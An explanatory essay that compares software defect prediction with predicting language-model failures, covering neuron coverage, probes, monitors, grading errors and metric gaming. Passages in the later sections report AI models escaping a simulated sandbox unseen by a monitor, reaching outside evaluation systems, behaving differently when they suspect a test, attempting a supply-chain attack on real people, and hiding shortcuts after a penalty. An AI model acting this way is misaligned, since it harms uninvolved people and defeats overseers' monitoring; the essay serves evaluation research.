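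In their example, a picture of a red car activates five of a small network's eight neurons, so coverage is 62.5%. If a picture of a face then activates two of the other three, coverage rises to 87.5%.

Pei and colleagues expected networks to make mistakes when unusual combinations of neurons are active. For example, a network that distinguishes cars from faces might mistake a clown's face for a car because of the red nose, and a random set of photographs is unlikely to include a clown.

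Their tool, DeepXplore, searches for such inputs using several networks trained for the same task. It starts with an input that all of them put in the same class c, picks one network j, and changes the input to increase

Σ (other networks' confidence in c) − λ₁ × (network j's confidence in c) + λ₂ × (activation of an unused neuron)

The first two terms push the networks towards disagreement, and the third raises coverage. λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the terms. When the networks disagree, at least one is probably wrong, so nobody has to label the input.

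DeepXplore found thousands of wrong behaviours in 15 networks. One driving network correctly turned left on a bend but turned right, into the guardrail, when the picture was slightly darker. The inputs it generated had 34.4% higher neuron coverage on average than the same number of random inputs, and retraining on them improved accuracy by up to 3%.

*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes several finer measures that other researchers proposed. One divides each neuron's range of activations on the training data into k sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. If a neuron ranged from 0 to 10 in training and k is 5, tests that produce activations of 1, 1.5 and 7 reach two of its five sections. Another measure counts activations outside the training range, and a third counts neurons that were among the k most active in their layer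 at least once.

### Does higher coverage find more failures?

DeepXplore searches directly for disagreement as well as for coverage, so its results do not show that coverage helped. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) makes this objection to coverage-based testing in general, attributing the faults found mainly to the search for inputs that fool the network. In its preliminary experiments, such inputs were spread throughout the regions that the coverage measures define, so reaching a new region did little to locate failures.

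Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested coverage more directly. They took two standard methods for altering pictures to fool a network and added a term that raises coverage by making neurons' activations more even. They produced 2,095 test sets for eight networks by varying the strength of this term and other settings. They checked whether sets with higher coverage fooled the network more often, contained more natural-looking pictures, and led to a more even mix of answers.

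| Property of the test set | Strong positive correlation with coverage | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the network | 2 of 64 results | 33 of 64 |
| Looks natural | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Even mix of answers | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Coverage also depends heavily on the threshold. In their example with six neurons, the same input covers 67% of the neurons with a threshold of 0 and 17% with a threshold of 0.75.

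Harel-Canada and colleagues report a lack of correlation between neuron coverage and finding defects, but they do not claim that neuron coverage is useless. The defects in their study were deliberately altered pictures, so it does not show how coverage relates to mistakes on ordinary inputs. Their results are still good evidence against generating tests just to raise coverage. They add that code coverage may not correlate with finding defects in ordinary programs either.

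Some evidence favours coverage. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* confirms that coverage-based methods find fewer defects than methods that follow the gradient of the loss. However, retraining on the inputs from the gradient methods did not repair the defects that the coverage methods had found, so the two seem to find different problems. In response to the critics, researchers also proposed measuring the distribution of a whole layer's outputs instead of counting neurons. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) critically review that proposal in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*.

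A coverage measure scores a set of tests, not individual neurons, so even a good one would not locate faults. An engineer could instead count how often each neuron is active when the network fails. But a neuron that is active in 90% of failures may also be active in 85% of correct answers, and changing it could make some of those answers wrong.

### What single neurons do

A risk score for a neuron would be easier to use if the neuron had an identifiable role, but for years researchers doubted that most neurons did. A well-known neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and many researchers concluded that networks save space by representing unrelated concepts with the same neurons. Such a neuron would resemble a file made of fragments from unrelated programs.

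Several publications from late 2026 dispute this view. Cammarata's October 2026 essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. From preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A 2023 project that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what counts as a single job.

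Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. A neuron in a language model always adds the same list of numbers to the model's running calculation, multiplied by its activation:

contribution = activation × output vector

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct activates on a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The questions have little in common, but the neuron makes the word "John" more likely in both. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

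Short descriptions of neurons can also be used to predict accurately when the neurons fire. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents describe neurons in another Qwen model. A second language model then used each description to distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text, with 95% accuracy. They also switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the parts of the network they studied, and loss rose by only 2.9%.

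### Can neurons be scored for risk?

These results give engineers parts of a network that they can name and measure. They could record how often each neuron fires, how strongly, and how much it changed in the last round of training. A defect predictor would also need labels showing which neurons caused past failures, and these are much harder to get.

One reason is that a failure rarely depends on a single neuron. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though these neurons generally represent related concepts. An engineer could therefore interpret how the model recalls the fact, but could not label any single neuron as faulty.

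Larger models also use more neurons for each token. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai measured how many neurons 23 open models need per token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if each neuron has been described correctly, a list of 286,000 for one token does little to help locate a failure.

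A neuron can also work correctly and still contribute to a failure. If the model wrongly names John as the author of a book, the "John" neuron contributed to the mistake, but the fault may be in whatever activated it. Removing the neuron would also damage the correct answers that depend on it.

Neurons look more useful for tracing what a particular training run changed. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compares each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. The comparison helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had deliberately trained into models, including emergent misalignment. It resembles code churn measured neuron by neuron, and a developer could use it before release. It would guide an investigation rather than forecast failures, since the auditor would still have to work out what the changed neurons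 do and whether that is harmful.

### Predicting failure on a single input

Inputs are easier to label than neurons. A developer can give the model a question, check the answer and record a failure without knowing which part of the network caused it. The simplest measurement to pair with this label is the model's confidence, which was also a fairly good guide to which multiple-choice answers an update had changed from right to wrong. But for a long written answer, confidence can be measured only as the model writes it.

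A linear probe can make a prediction earlier. It is usually a logistic regression, like those engineers use to predict defects in files, but its inputs are thousands of the model's activations at one point in the text instead of code metrics. The developer fits the probe to questions with known outcomes, without changing the model.

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, read the activations at the end of the question, before the model began to answer. They tested several open models on mathematics and programming. The table shows the results for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B on three sets of mathematics problems. The model answered each problem five times, and its most common answer was used as its final answer. The last four columns give AUROCs for predicting whether that answer was right.

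| Reasoning effort | Answers right | Linear probe | Small neural network | Words in the question | Length of the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

The probe predicted better than word counts from the question at every level, so the activations contain information about this model's chances that word counts don't contain. But the probe's predictions got worse as the model reasoned more, probably because the outcome then depends more on steps the model has not yet taken when the probe makes its prediction.

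Lugoloobi and colleagues think the activations still contain the information in a form that a linear probe cannot read, because a small neural network given the same activations reached 0.76 at high effort. But when they predicted the model's success rate on a set of competition problems, the network did worse than the linear probe at all three effort levels, and much worse at high effort. Leading models now reason at length before answering hard questions, so the bottom row of the table is the most relevant to them.

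The probe's advantage over simple measurements also varied between models. For Qwen2.5-1.5B answering once, question length had an AUROC of 0.73 and the linear probe 0.68. For one small DeepSeek model on programming problems, predictions from the words of the question were slightly better than the probe's. A developer should therefore compare a probe with these simple alternatives.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) gives another reason for such comparisons: probes and other methods for explaining networks can produce plausible results even for networks with random, untrained weights. A random network still converts different questions into different activations, so a probe may succeed by recognising the kind of question rather than anything the model has learned about its own abilities.

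Human difficulty scores are a poor substitute for a model's own results when predicting its failures. On competition problems with difficulty scores based on students' answers, probes predicted human difficulty more accurately (rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87) than they predicted the model's success rate (0.40 to 0.64). But a probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B's own results predicted its failures better than the human scores did. A problem that most students fail may be easy for a model, and the difference between human and model difficulty grew as the model reasoned more.

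### Predicting failure from a task's demands

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation* (2025), Lexin Zhou and colleagues predicted success from descriptions of the task rather than from activations. They wrote 18 scales for what a task demands, such as specialist knowledge or reasoning, and automatically rated questions from 63 tasks on each scale. They then fitted a statistical model relating these ratings to the successes and failures of each of 15 language models.

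Suppose a model usually gets questions rated up to 3 for reasoning right but fails most of those rated 4. It will probably fail a new question rated 4, even on a subject the earlier tests didn't cover. This may be why the method did better than predictors based on numerical summaries of the text or on fine-tuned language models, especially on new tasks and benchmarks.

The ratings resemble product metrics for code because they describe the question without running the model on it. A company that rents access to a model can use them, but it can't use a probe, which requires the model's activations. The company still needs a record of the current model's successes and failures, because the same rating may mean high risk for one model and almost none for its successor.

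### Detecting a failure and warning of one

Some failures begin partway through an answer. A language model might write several good paragraphs and then repeat the same sentence until it reaches the length limit. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) call the first token of the failure its onset. A monitor can raise an alarm before the onset, raise it afterward, or classify the finished answer.

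Suppose a model starts repeating itself at token 1,000 and the limit is 4,096 tokens. One monitor raises its alarm at token 850, another at token 1,100 and a third at token 4,096. If all three flag the same answers, they may have the same AUROC, because it is usually calculated without considering when the alarm came. The first monitor gives the system a chance to prevent the failure, the second can only cut it short, and the third is too late to do either.

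De Negri and colleagues' evaluation method, PREWARN, has three steps:

1. Set the alarm threshold on one set of answers, so that no more than a chosen share of the healthy ones, such as 5%, raise an alarm.
2. Run the monitor on new answers with this threshold fixed.
3. Compare the time of each alarm with the onset of the failure.

With 1,000 healthy answers and a limit of 5%, the threshold would be the lowest at which no more than 50 of them raise an alarm. Fixing the threshold in advance matters because a monitor that raises alarms constantly would warn of every failure.

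The method was tested on repetition in three open models, Apertus-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, each answering 3,630 prompts ten times. Claude Sonnet 5 labelled the answers that ran to the 4,096-token limit and marked where any repetition began, and people checked these labels in the test data. The probes were trained to respond starting 256 tokens before the repetition began. A "frozen" probe reads the model's ordinary activations. An "adapted" probe also uses LoRA to change the layers below it, so the system must run those layers a second time to leave the original answer unaffected.

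The researchers used six baselines that need no training. One responds only when an answer reaches the length limit, three measure repetition in the text, and two measure the model's confidence, which rises when it repeats itself. This table covers only failing answers that triggered an alarm, and shows how often the first alarm came before the onset.

| | Apertus | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
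| Frozen probe | 66% | 59% | 26% |
| Adapted probe | 72% | 58% | 39% |
| Best untrained baseline | 30% | 36% | 20% |
| Random alarms | 25% | 34% | 17% |

On Apertus and Llama, the probes warned of most failures, with the median first alarm 137 to 232 tokens before the onset. On Mistral, they detected nearly all failures, but usually after the repetition had started. None of the baselines warned much more often than random alarms, since text has to repeat before anything can measure the repetition.

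AUROC showed almost none of these differences. The rule that only checks the length limit had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on all three models, although it never gave a warning. De Negri and colleagues also ranked 27 probes for Apertus, first by AUROC and then by the share of the 256 tokens before the onset that each one flagged. The two rankings had a Kendall's τ of 0.33, so they agreed on the order of only about two-thirds of the pairs.

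A 5% false-alarm rate still produces many false alarms, because only a few per cent of answers fail. In the Apertus test, 116 of 3,650 answers failed. The frozen probe flagged virtually all of those, about 76 of them in time, but it also flagged roughly 200 healthy answers. Restarting every flagged answer would therefore prevent at most about 76 failures while restarting about 200 good answers. That might be worthwhile for repetition, since a failing answer can waste thousands of tokens.

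The warnings also depended on the kind of prompt. On prompts from two sources held out of training, the frozen probe's early-warning rate fell to 20% for Llama and 12% for Mistral. On Apertus and Llama, repetition usually began after a healthy answer would have ended, so the probes may have responded partly to length. People can also mark the onset of repetition fairly consistently, but it would be harder to mark the token at which an answer becomes flattering.

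### What to do with a risky input

A reviewer who finds a fault in a risky file can correct it for every user before release. A risky input usually arrives while somebody is waiting for an answer. The system can send it to a stronger model or a person, allow more time for reasoning, ask the user to clarify, or decline to answer. Lugoloobi and colleagues used their probes to choose among models of different cost. On one set of mathematics problems, this matched the accuracy of the best single model at up to 70% lower cost.

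None of these responses repairs the model, so the work has to be repeated. Suppose a shop's chatbot gets 10,000 questions a day and would answer 300 wrongly. A predictor flags 1,000 questions, including 180 of those 300, and staff answer the flagged ones. Staff will have to answer about 1,000 more the next day, and 120 wrong answers will still reach customers each day. In contrast, the software team in the 200-file example inspected 40 files once, and the 12 faults it fixed stayed fixed unless a later change brought them back.

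When an input is risky, a system can run the language model on it several times and take the majority answer. Rerunning is less useful for a program with a systematic fault, which will usually fail again under the same conditions, but a language model may give a different answer each time. If the model answers a question correctly in 70% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the majority of five answers will be right about 84% of the time. If it is right in 30% of attempts, the majority will be right only about 16% of the time, so the system should send the question elsewhere. A predictor therefore has to estimate the probability of failure as well as rank the questions.

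To make a lasting repair, engineers have to look for what the risky inputs have in common. They can check a sample of the flagged inputs, group the ones that really fail, and add examples of each group to the tests and the training data. After retraining, they have to check for negative flips, which are inputs that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Sometimes the cause is in ordinary code. If most of the complaints that a model misfiles are longer than 50 words, the cause may be a line of code that cuts off every message at 50 words, and correcting it might not require any retraining.

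## Testing the predictors: labels, transfer and practical use

Most scores reported so far come from researchers who tested predictors on records they assembled themselves. If the labels in those records are wrong, the scores are wrong too. Even an accurate score may not hold for another product or change what anyone does.

### How often SZZ gets the label wrong

SZZ is a procedure that matches commits to bug reports and traces the repaired lines back to an earlier change. *SZZ in the time of Pull Requests* (2022) reports that 8 of the 15 public defect data sets known in August 2019 were labelled with SZZ. Herbold and colleagues checked SZZ's results on 398 releases of 38 Apache projects, partly by reading commit messages and bug reports themselves.

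Only about half of the commits that SZZ identified as bug fixes were bug fixes, and it missed about a fifth of the real ones. Some of the mistakes come from matching numbers in commit messages to report numbers. A core developer of Apache Nutch once filed a test report with the number 1, so SZZ treats every commit by that developer with a 1 in its message as a bug fix. In another project, many reports were never assigned to a developer, which breaks one of SZZ's conditions, and SZZ found only 18.8% of the correct links.

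Mislabeled bug reports cause more trouble. Herbold and colleagues found that about 43% of the reports developers had marked as bugs described something else, such as a request for a new feature. Developers have little reason to correct the label, because they may want to make the change either way.

Assigning bugs to releases by the six-month rule adds further errors. For each file it correctly labelled defective, the rule missed two defective files. It also mislabelled one clean file as defective according to the paper's abstract, or roughly two according to its list of findings.

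Suppose a release has 60 defective files. At the abstract's rates, the labels would mark 20 of them as defective, along with 20 clean files. A perfect predictor would flag all 60 defective files and no others. Its measured precision would be 33%, because only 20 of those 60 files carry the label, and its measured recall would be 50%, because 20 of the 40 labelled files are clean. A worse predictor could score higher by learning how people fill in the bug tracker.

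Wrong labels seem to do more harm in testing than in training. Herbold and colleagues found that mislabelled training data did not significantly change how much money a predictor could save, while mislabelled test data could significantly alter the results. This makes sense if the errors are fairly random, because training averages them out over thousands of rows, while each wrong test label affects the score directly. But Herbold and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which noisy training labels left precision about the same but typically reduced recall by 32% to 44%. A team that can check only a few hundred labels should probably start with the test set.

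### Grading what a model did

To label a model's behaviour, someone has to grade its answers, often without a specification of correct behaviour. Two careful graders may disagree, for example, about whether praise for a decent essay is flattery.

Small grading errors can badly distort the results when failures are rare. Suppose a model flatters the user in 1% of its answers, and an automated grader flags 90% of those answers but also 2% of the rest. Of 10,000 answers, it flags 90 that flatter and 198 that don't. The measured rate is 2.9%, and more than two-thirds of the failure labels are wrong. If the next version flatters half as often, the measured rate falls only to 2.4%.

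The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) revised its cheating monitor several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on examples that people had identified. AISI still treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds. In one case, a configuration mistake had made a cyber-security task impossible to solve. The model kept working on it, even running code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. A label recording only whether the model solved the task would have shown an ordinary failure and missed the cheating.

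The choice of denominator can also change a comparison. AISI tested whether models could escape from a weak simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can do, without alerting a monitor that had access only to their actions. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 without its safeguards succeeded in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Those percentages exclude refusals, which made up 64% of Mythos 5.2's runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. An earlier model that never refused and succeeded 14% of the time would have nearly the same rate across all runs. The success rate per attempt is better for judging how well a model can evade monitoring, while the rate across all runs is better for forecasting how often it will.

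### When a model suspects a test

A language model may recognise a test and behave differently because of it, whereas measuring a source file doesn't change its faults. AISI published its findings on this in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). 凤凰网 reports that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

Considering the possibility is different from believing it, and the model might have behaved the same way anyway. But the test then gives little direct evidence about how the model behaves when the thought doesn't occur to it. If s is the share of runs in which the model suspects a test,

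measured failure rate = s × (rate when suspicious) + (1 − s) × (rate when not suspicious)

Suppose a model fails in 1% of runs when it suspects a test and 10% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs (s = 96%), its measured failure rate is 1.36%. If it suspects a test in only 5% of real tasks, it will fail in 9.55% of all real tasks, about seven times the labelled rate.

Finding no failures would also be less reassuring, because only about 40 of 1,000 test runs would be free of suspicion. When n trials produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. Those 40 runs would therefore show only that the failure rate without suspicion is below about 7.5%, whereas 1,000 such runs would put it below 0.3%. The 40 runs may also be unrepresentative, for example if they involve the simplest tasks.

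Suspecting a test can also make a model behave worse. During an AISI evaluation in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. Such attacks reach their victims through software they rely on. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model often reasoned, without valid justification, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

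Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right for failure labels, because excluding every run in which the model wrote that it was in a simulation would have removed runs much like the real incident.

Nobody seems to know how large the overall effect of evaluation awareness is for current models. As cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic's audit found that awareness of a test was connected to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three recent models. But the company gives little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

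A constant bias in the labels would do limited damage, because a predictor could still rank models correctly. A bias that grows with each version is worse, because it can look like improvement. If the measured rate of bad behaviour falls from 4% to 2%, the new model may behave better or may just recognise more of the tests as tests, and a predictor fitted to these labels will learn some mixture of the two.

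Removing suspicious runs from the data may not solve this either, because models can now do more reasoning without writing it down. Without written working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. A model that can do this may be able to consider whether it is in a test and leave no trace of this in the text. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that allow models to be monitored are weakening, some faster than they expected. Replaying real conversations, as OpenAI does, should give a model fewer clues that it is in a test, but a developer would need to check this for each new model.

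### Moving a predictor to another project

A new software project has no record of past defects, so researchers have tried using predictors built for older projects. In 2009, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this on 12 systems. They made 622 predictions, each with a model fitted to one project and applied to another, and counted a prediction as successful if its precision, recall and accuracy all reached 0.75. Only 21 predictions (3.4%) succeeded.

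That is a high standard where defects are rare. The predictor in the example with 200 files would have failed on both precision and recall, even though it was clearly better than random inspection. Some of the other 601 predictions may also have been useful. More seriously, a team could not easily tell in advance which predictions would be useful. Choosing a project from the same domain or with the same development process was not enough.

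According to Microsoft slides about the experiment, for example, a model fitted to Firefox predicted defects in Internet Explorer with a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.88. A model fitted to Internet Explorer predicted defects in Firefox with a precision of 0.54 and a recall of only 0.04. If Firefox had 100 defective files, the Internet Explorer model would have flagged about 7 files, 4 of them defective.

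A difference in scale could produce that result. If a model learns from a project with very long files that only files above 3,000 lines are risky, it will flag almost nothing in a project where the longest file has 1,500. One remedy is to standardise each measurement within its own project:

standardised value = (value − project average) / project standard deviation

A file of 3,000 lines scores 2 in a project where the average is 1,000 and the standard deviation is 1,000. A file of 600 lines also scores 2 in a project where both numbers are 200. The model can then treat the two files as equally long for their projects.

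In *A Comparative Study to Benchmark Cross-project Defect Prediction Approaches*, Herbold, Trautsch and Grabowski replicated 24 methods published from 2008 to 2015 and tested them on five collections of data. The best was a standardisation method that Camargo Cruz and Ochimizu proposed in 2009, so the field had made less progress on the problem since then than the number of publications suggests.

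Standardisation doesn't need any labels from the new project, but it does need many files to calculate an average and a spread. A developer can also standardise across many datasets or many questions to a chatbot. But when the unit of prediction is a whole model, a new training method may have produced only one model, which isn't enough to calculate a spread.

### Transfer between training runs and tasks

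Predictors of training runs have similar difficulties. Zhao and colleagues fitted a forest of randomised decision trees to their benchmark's training data and applied it to the runs that users shared on Hugging Face. Its errors were 1.24 times as large as those from repeating the last observed value.

Language models transferred better, but only to some kinds of run. On 140 shared fine-tuning runs, their errors were 0.55 to 0.64 times those of a baseline that repeats the last value. On shared reinforcement learning runs the ratio was 0.96 to 1.04, essentially no better than the baseline. This is discouraging for forecasting current models, whose developers rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

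An ordinary test can hide such problems if it mixes familiar units together. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) gives an example in which an AI agent attempted two programming tasks ten times each, failing once on the first and nine times on the second. A predictor that gives each attempt its task's failure rate, 0.1 or 0.9, has an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 attempts.

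The 10 failures and 10 successes form 100 pairs. In 81 of them, a failure on the hard task correctly ranks above a success on the easy one. In another 18, both attempts are at the same task, so they tie and the pair counts as half right. The remaining pair is in the wrong order. The total is 81 + 9 = 90 out of 100, which gives an AUROC of 0.90. Within either task, though, the AUROC is 0.5, because all ten attempts have the same score.

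In one of the paper's larger comparisons, only about 0.07% of the pairs of failing and successful attempts came from the same task, so the overall AUROC barely measures whether a predictor can tell the two apart within a task. This predictor also can't score a task nobody has attempted. A fair test of transfer has to leave out whole tasks, projects or series of runs instead of randomly chosen attempts.

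### How many independent models there are

Software researchers can collect hundreds of projects. The leading AI models come from a handful of companies, and successive models from one company share code, data and staff. Twenty such models contain less information than twenty unrelated ones. Statisticians often approximate the loss with

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of models, m is how many come from each company, and ρ is how strongly models from the same company resemble each other. With 20 models from four companies and a ρ of 0.6, the effective number is 20 / 3.4, or about 6. That is too few to fit even the four inputs of the forecaster for fine-tuning data, let alone the dozens of measurements in a typical defect predictor. Adding small open models increases the number, but then the predictor has to transfer from small models to large ones.

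Waiting for more models doesn't help much if the methods change in the meantime. A predictor fitted to OpenAI's earlier models would have gone out of date within months when the company's pretraining loss began to fall faster in early 2026. A new model may therefore differ from its predecessor at the same company as much as one software project differs from another.

Prediction is more promising for smaller units, such as individual questions. A developer can have a new model answer 10,000 questions, label the answers and fit a new predictor of which questions the model gets wrong. This doesn't require assuming that older models behaved the same way, but it works only for failures that show up in a test.

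### How much depends on the researchers

Results can also fail to transfer from one research group to another. In *Researcher bias*, Shepperd, Bowes and Hall (2014) combined many published results on defect prediction and found that performance depended more on which research group did the work than on any other factor they examined, including the choice of algorithm. They recommended blind analysis, in which whoever analyses the results doesn't know which method produced them, along with better reporting and more studies shared between groups.

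Tantithamthavorn and colleagues disputed this in *Comments on "Researcher bias"*. Research groups tend to reuse the same data sets and metric families, so a group's effect is hard to separate from that of its data and metrics. When Tantithamthavorn and colleagues reduced this overlap, the research group mattered less than the metric family. Shepperd, Hall and Bowes replied in *Authors' Reply to “Comments on 'Researcher Bias'”* that the new analysis used only 21% of their original data.

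Suppose group A always uses telephone software and reports an average AUROC of 0.70, while group B always uses web browsers and reports 0.80. Group B may be more skilful or may evaluate its own methods more leniently, or defects in browsers may be easier to predict. More results of the same kind would not show which explanation is right, so each group would have to analyse the other's data.

The disagreement is about the cause of the differences, and either explanation is a reason not to rely on a single study. Research on learned systems has the same problem, and often only one or two groups work on each predictor. Different groups have already disagreed about whether complexity measures predict the effect of network depth, and about whether the distance between model versions predicts forgetting.

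Registering forecasts in advance, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.4, prevents researchers from choosing whichever version of a method happened to work. It doesn't protect against mistakes they make in both the forecast and the grading.

### Whether anyone acts on a forecast

Lewis, Lin and colleagues (2013) deployed a bug predictor across Google and found no identifiable change in how developers behaved (*Does Bug Prediction Support Human Developers?*). Even an accurate tool could have had this result, because a warning that a file has often needed fixes doesn't tell a developer what is wrong with it, and people who work on the file every day probably already know that it is troublesome.

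Boyter (2015) quotes a researcher involved in the work who considered the project a success because it showed the field what would have to change before predictions were useful to people. The researcher thought automated uses, such as deciding which tests to run first, were more promising.

Suppose a full set of tests takes ten hours and one test will fail. In random order, developers wait five hours on average to find out. If a predictor puts the failing test in the first fifth of the list 60% of the time, the same accuracy as in the example with 200 files, the average wait is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 6 = 3 hours. False alarms do almost no harm here because all the tests run eventually, and developers don't have to believe the predictor.

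Avaya, BlackBerry and Cisco have also found predictions useful for individual code changes, and adopted predictors that score changes as developers submit them. A score for a new change is easier to act on than a score for an old file because the developer can ask for another review before merging the change.

For learned systems, the use with the clearest measured benefit so far is also automatic, with probes helping to send each question to a cheaper or more expensive model. The agent predictor with an AUROC of 0.5 within each task would also be useful for this, because knowing that a task is hard is enough to give it a better model or more attempts, but it would not help decide whether to stop an attempt under way.

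Acting on forecasts about whole models is harder to automate. If a simulation suggests that an unreleased model will lie about its tools three times as often, somebody has to decide whether to delay the release. A field trial would compare what developers did with and without such forecasts, as Lewis and colleagues did for bug predictions. Detecting a difference would take a long time because each company has only a few releases a year.

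### When a metric becomes a target

If people act on a metric, they may change the number without changing what it was meant to measure. This is often called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart.

Suppose a company enforces McCabe's limit of 10 on cyclomatic complexity, and a programmer has a function with 13 decisions and a complexity of 14. The programmer moves 7 of the decisions into a second function that the first one calls. The two functions have complexities of 7 and 8, so both pass. But the program still makes the same 13 decisions, and a tester has as many combinations to consider. Similarly, a programmer whose large changes keep getting high risk scores could submit a 400-line change as eight changes of 50 lines.

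Sometimes the target does improve the code, for instance if splitting the function makes it easier to read. But the team can no longer use past data to judge how risky a complexity of 8 is, because the programmers behind that data weren't trying to get under the limit. The team would have to refit its predictor.

Training is much more thorough than any programmer at finding ways to improve a number. Many developers already train on a complexity measure, through a technique called weight decay that penalises the squared weights:

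training objective = loss + λ × (sum of squared weights)

The two one-unit networks that both multiply their input by 6 had sums of squares of about 400 and 13. With a λ of 0.001, moving from the first to the second reduces the weight decay penalty from 0.40 to 0.013 without changing any output. Weight decay can still be useful for training. But when one network has smaller weights than another, its developer may have chosen a larger λ.

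The consequences are worse when the metric is a detector of bad behaviour. For example, Google's misapplied penalty led a model to leave more of its shortcuts unmentioned. The same could happen with a measurement inside the network. If a developer penalised activations along the persona vector for flattery, the model might stop flattering, or it might learn to flatter using activations the vector doesn't cover.

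A developer can make a metric less reliable by using it to choose among models, even without training on it. Suppose 20 training runs have true failure rates averaging 10%, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and the test adds random error with the same standard deviation. The lowest measured rate will average about 7.4%, but that run's true rate will average about 8.7%, because half of its apparent advantage is luck. Choosing that run is still sensible, but the developer should not report 7.4% as a forecast.

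A separate test can reveal both problems if the developer doesn't use it to train or choose the model. If flattery falls from 30% to 5% according to the grader used in training, but only from 30% to 22% according to independent graders with new questions, most of the improvement was specific to the first grader. A team that keeps changing its training until the second test also gives a good result will eventually need another test, because a test is independent only while it has no influence on the model.
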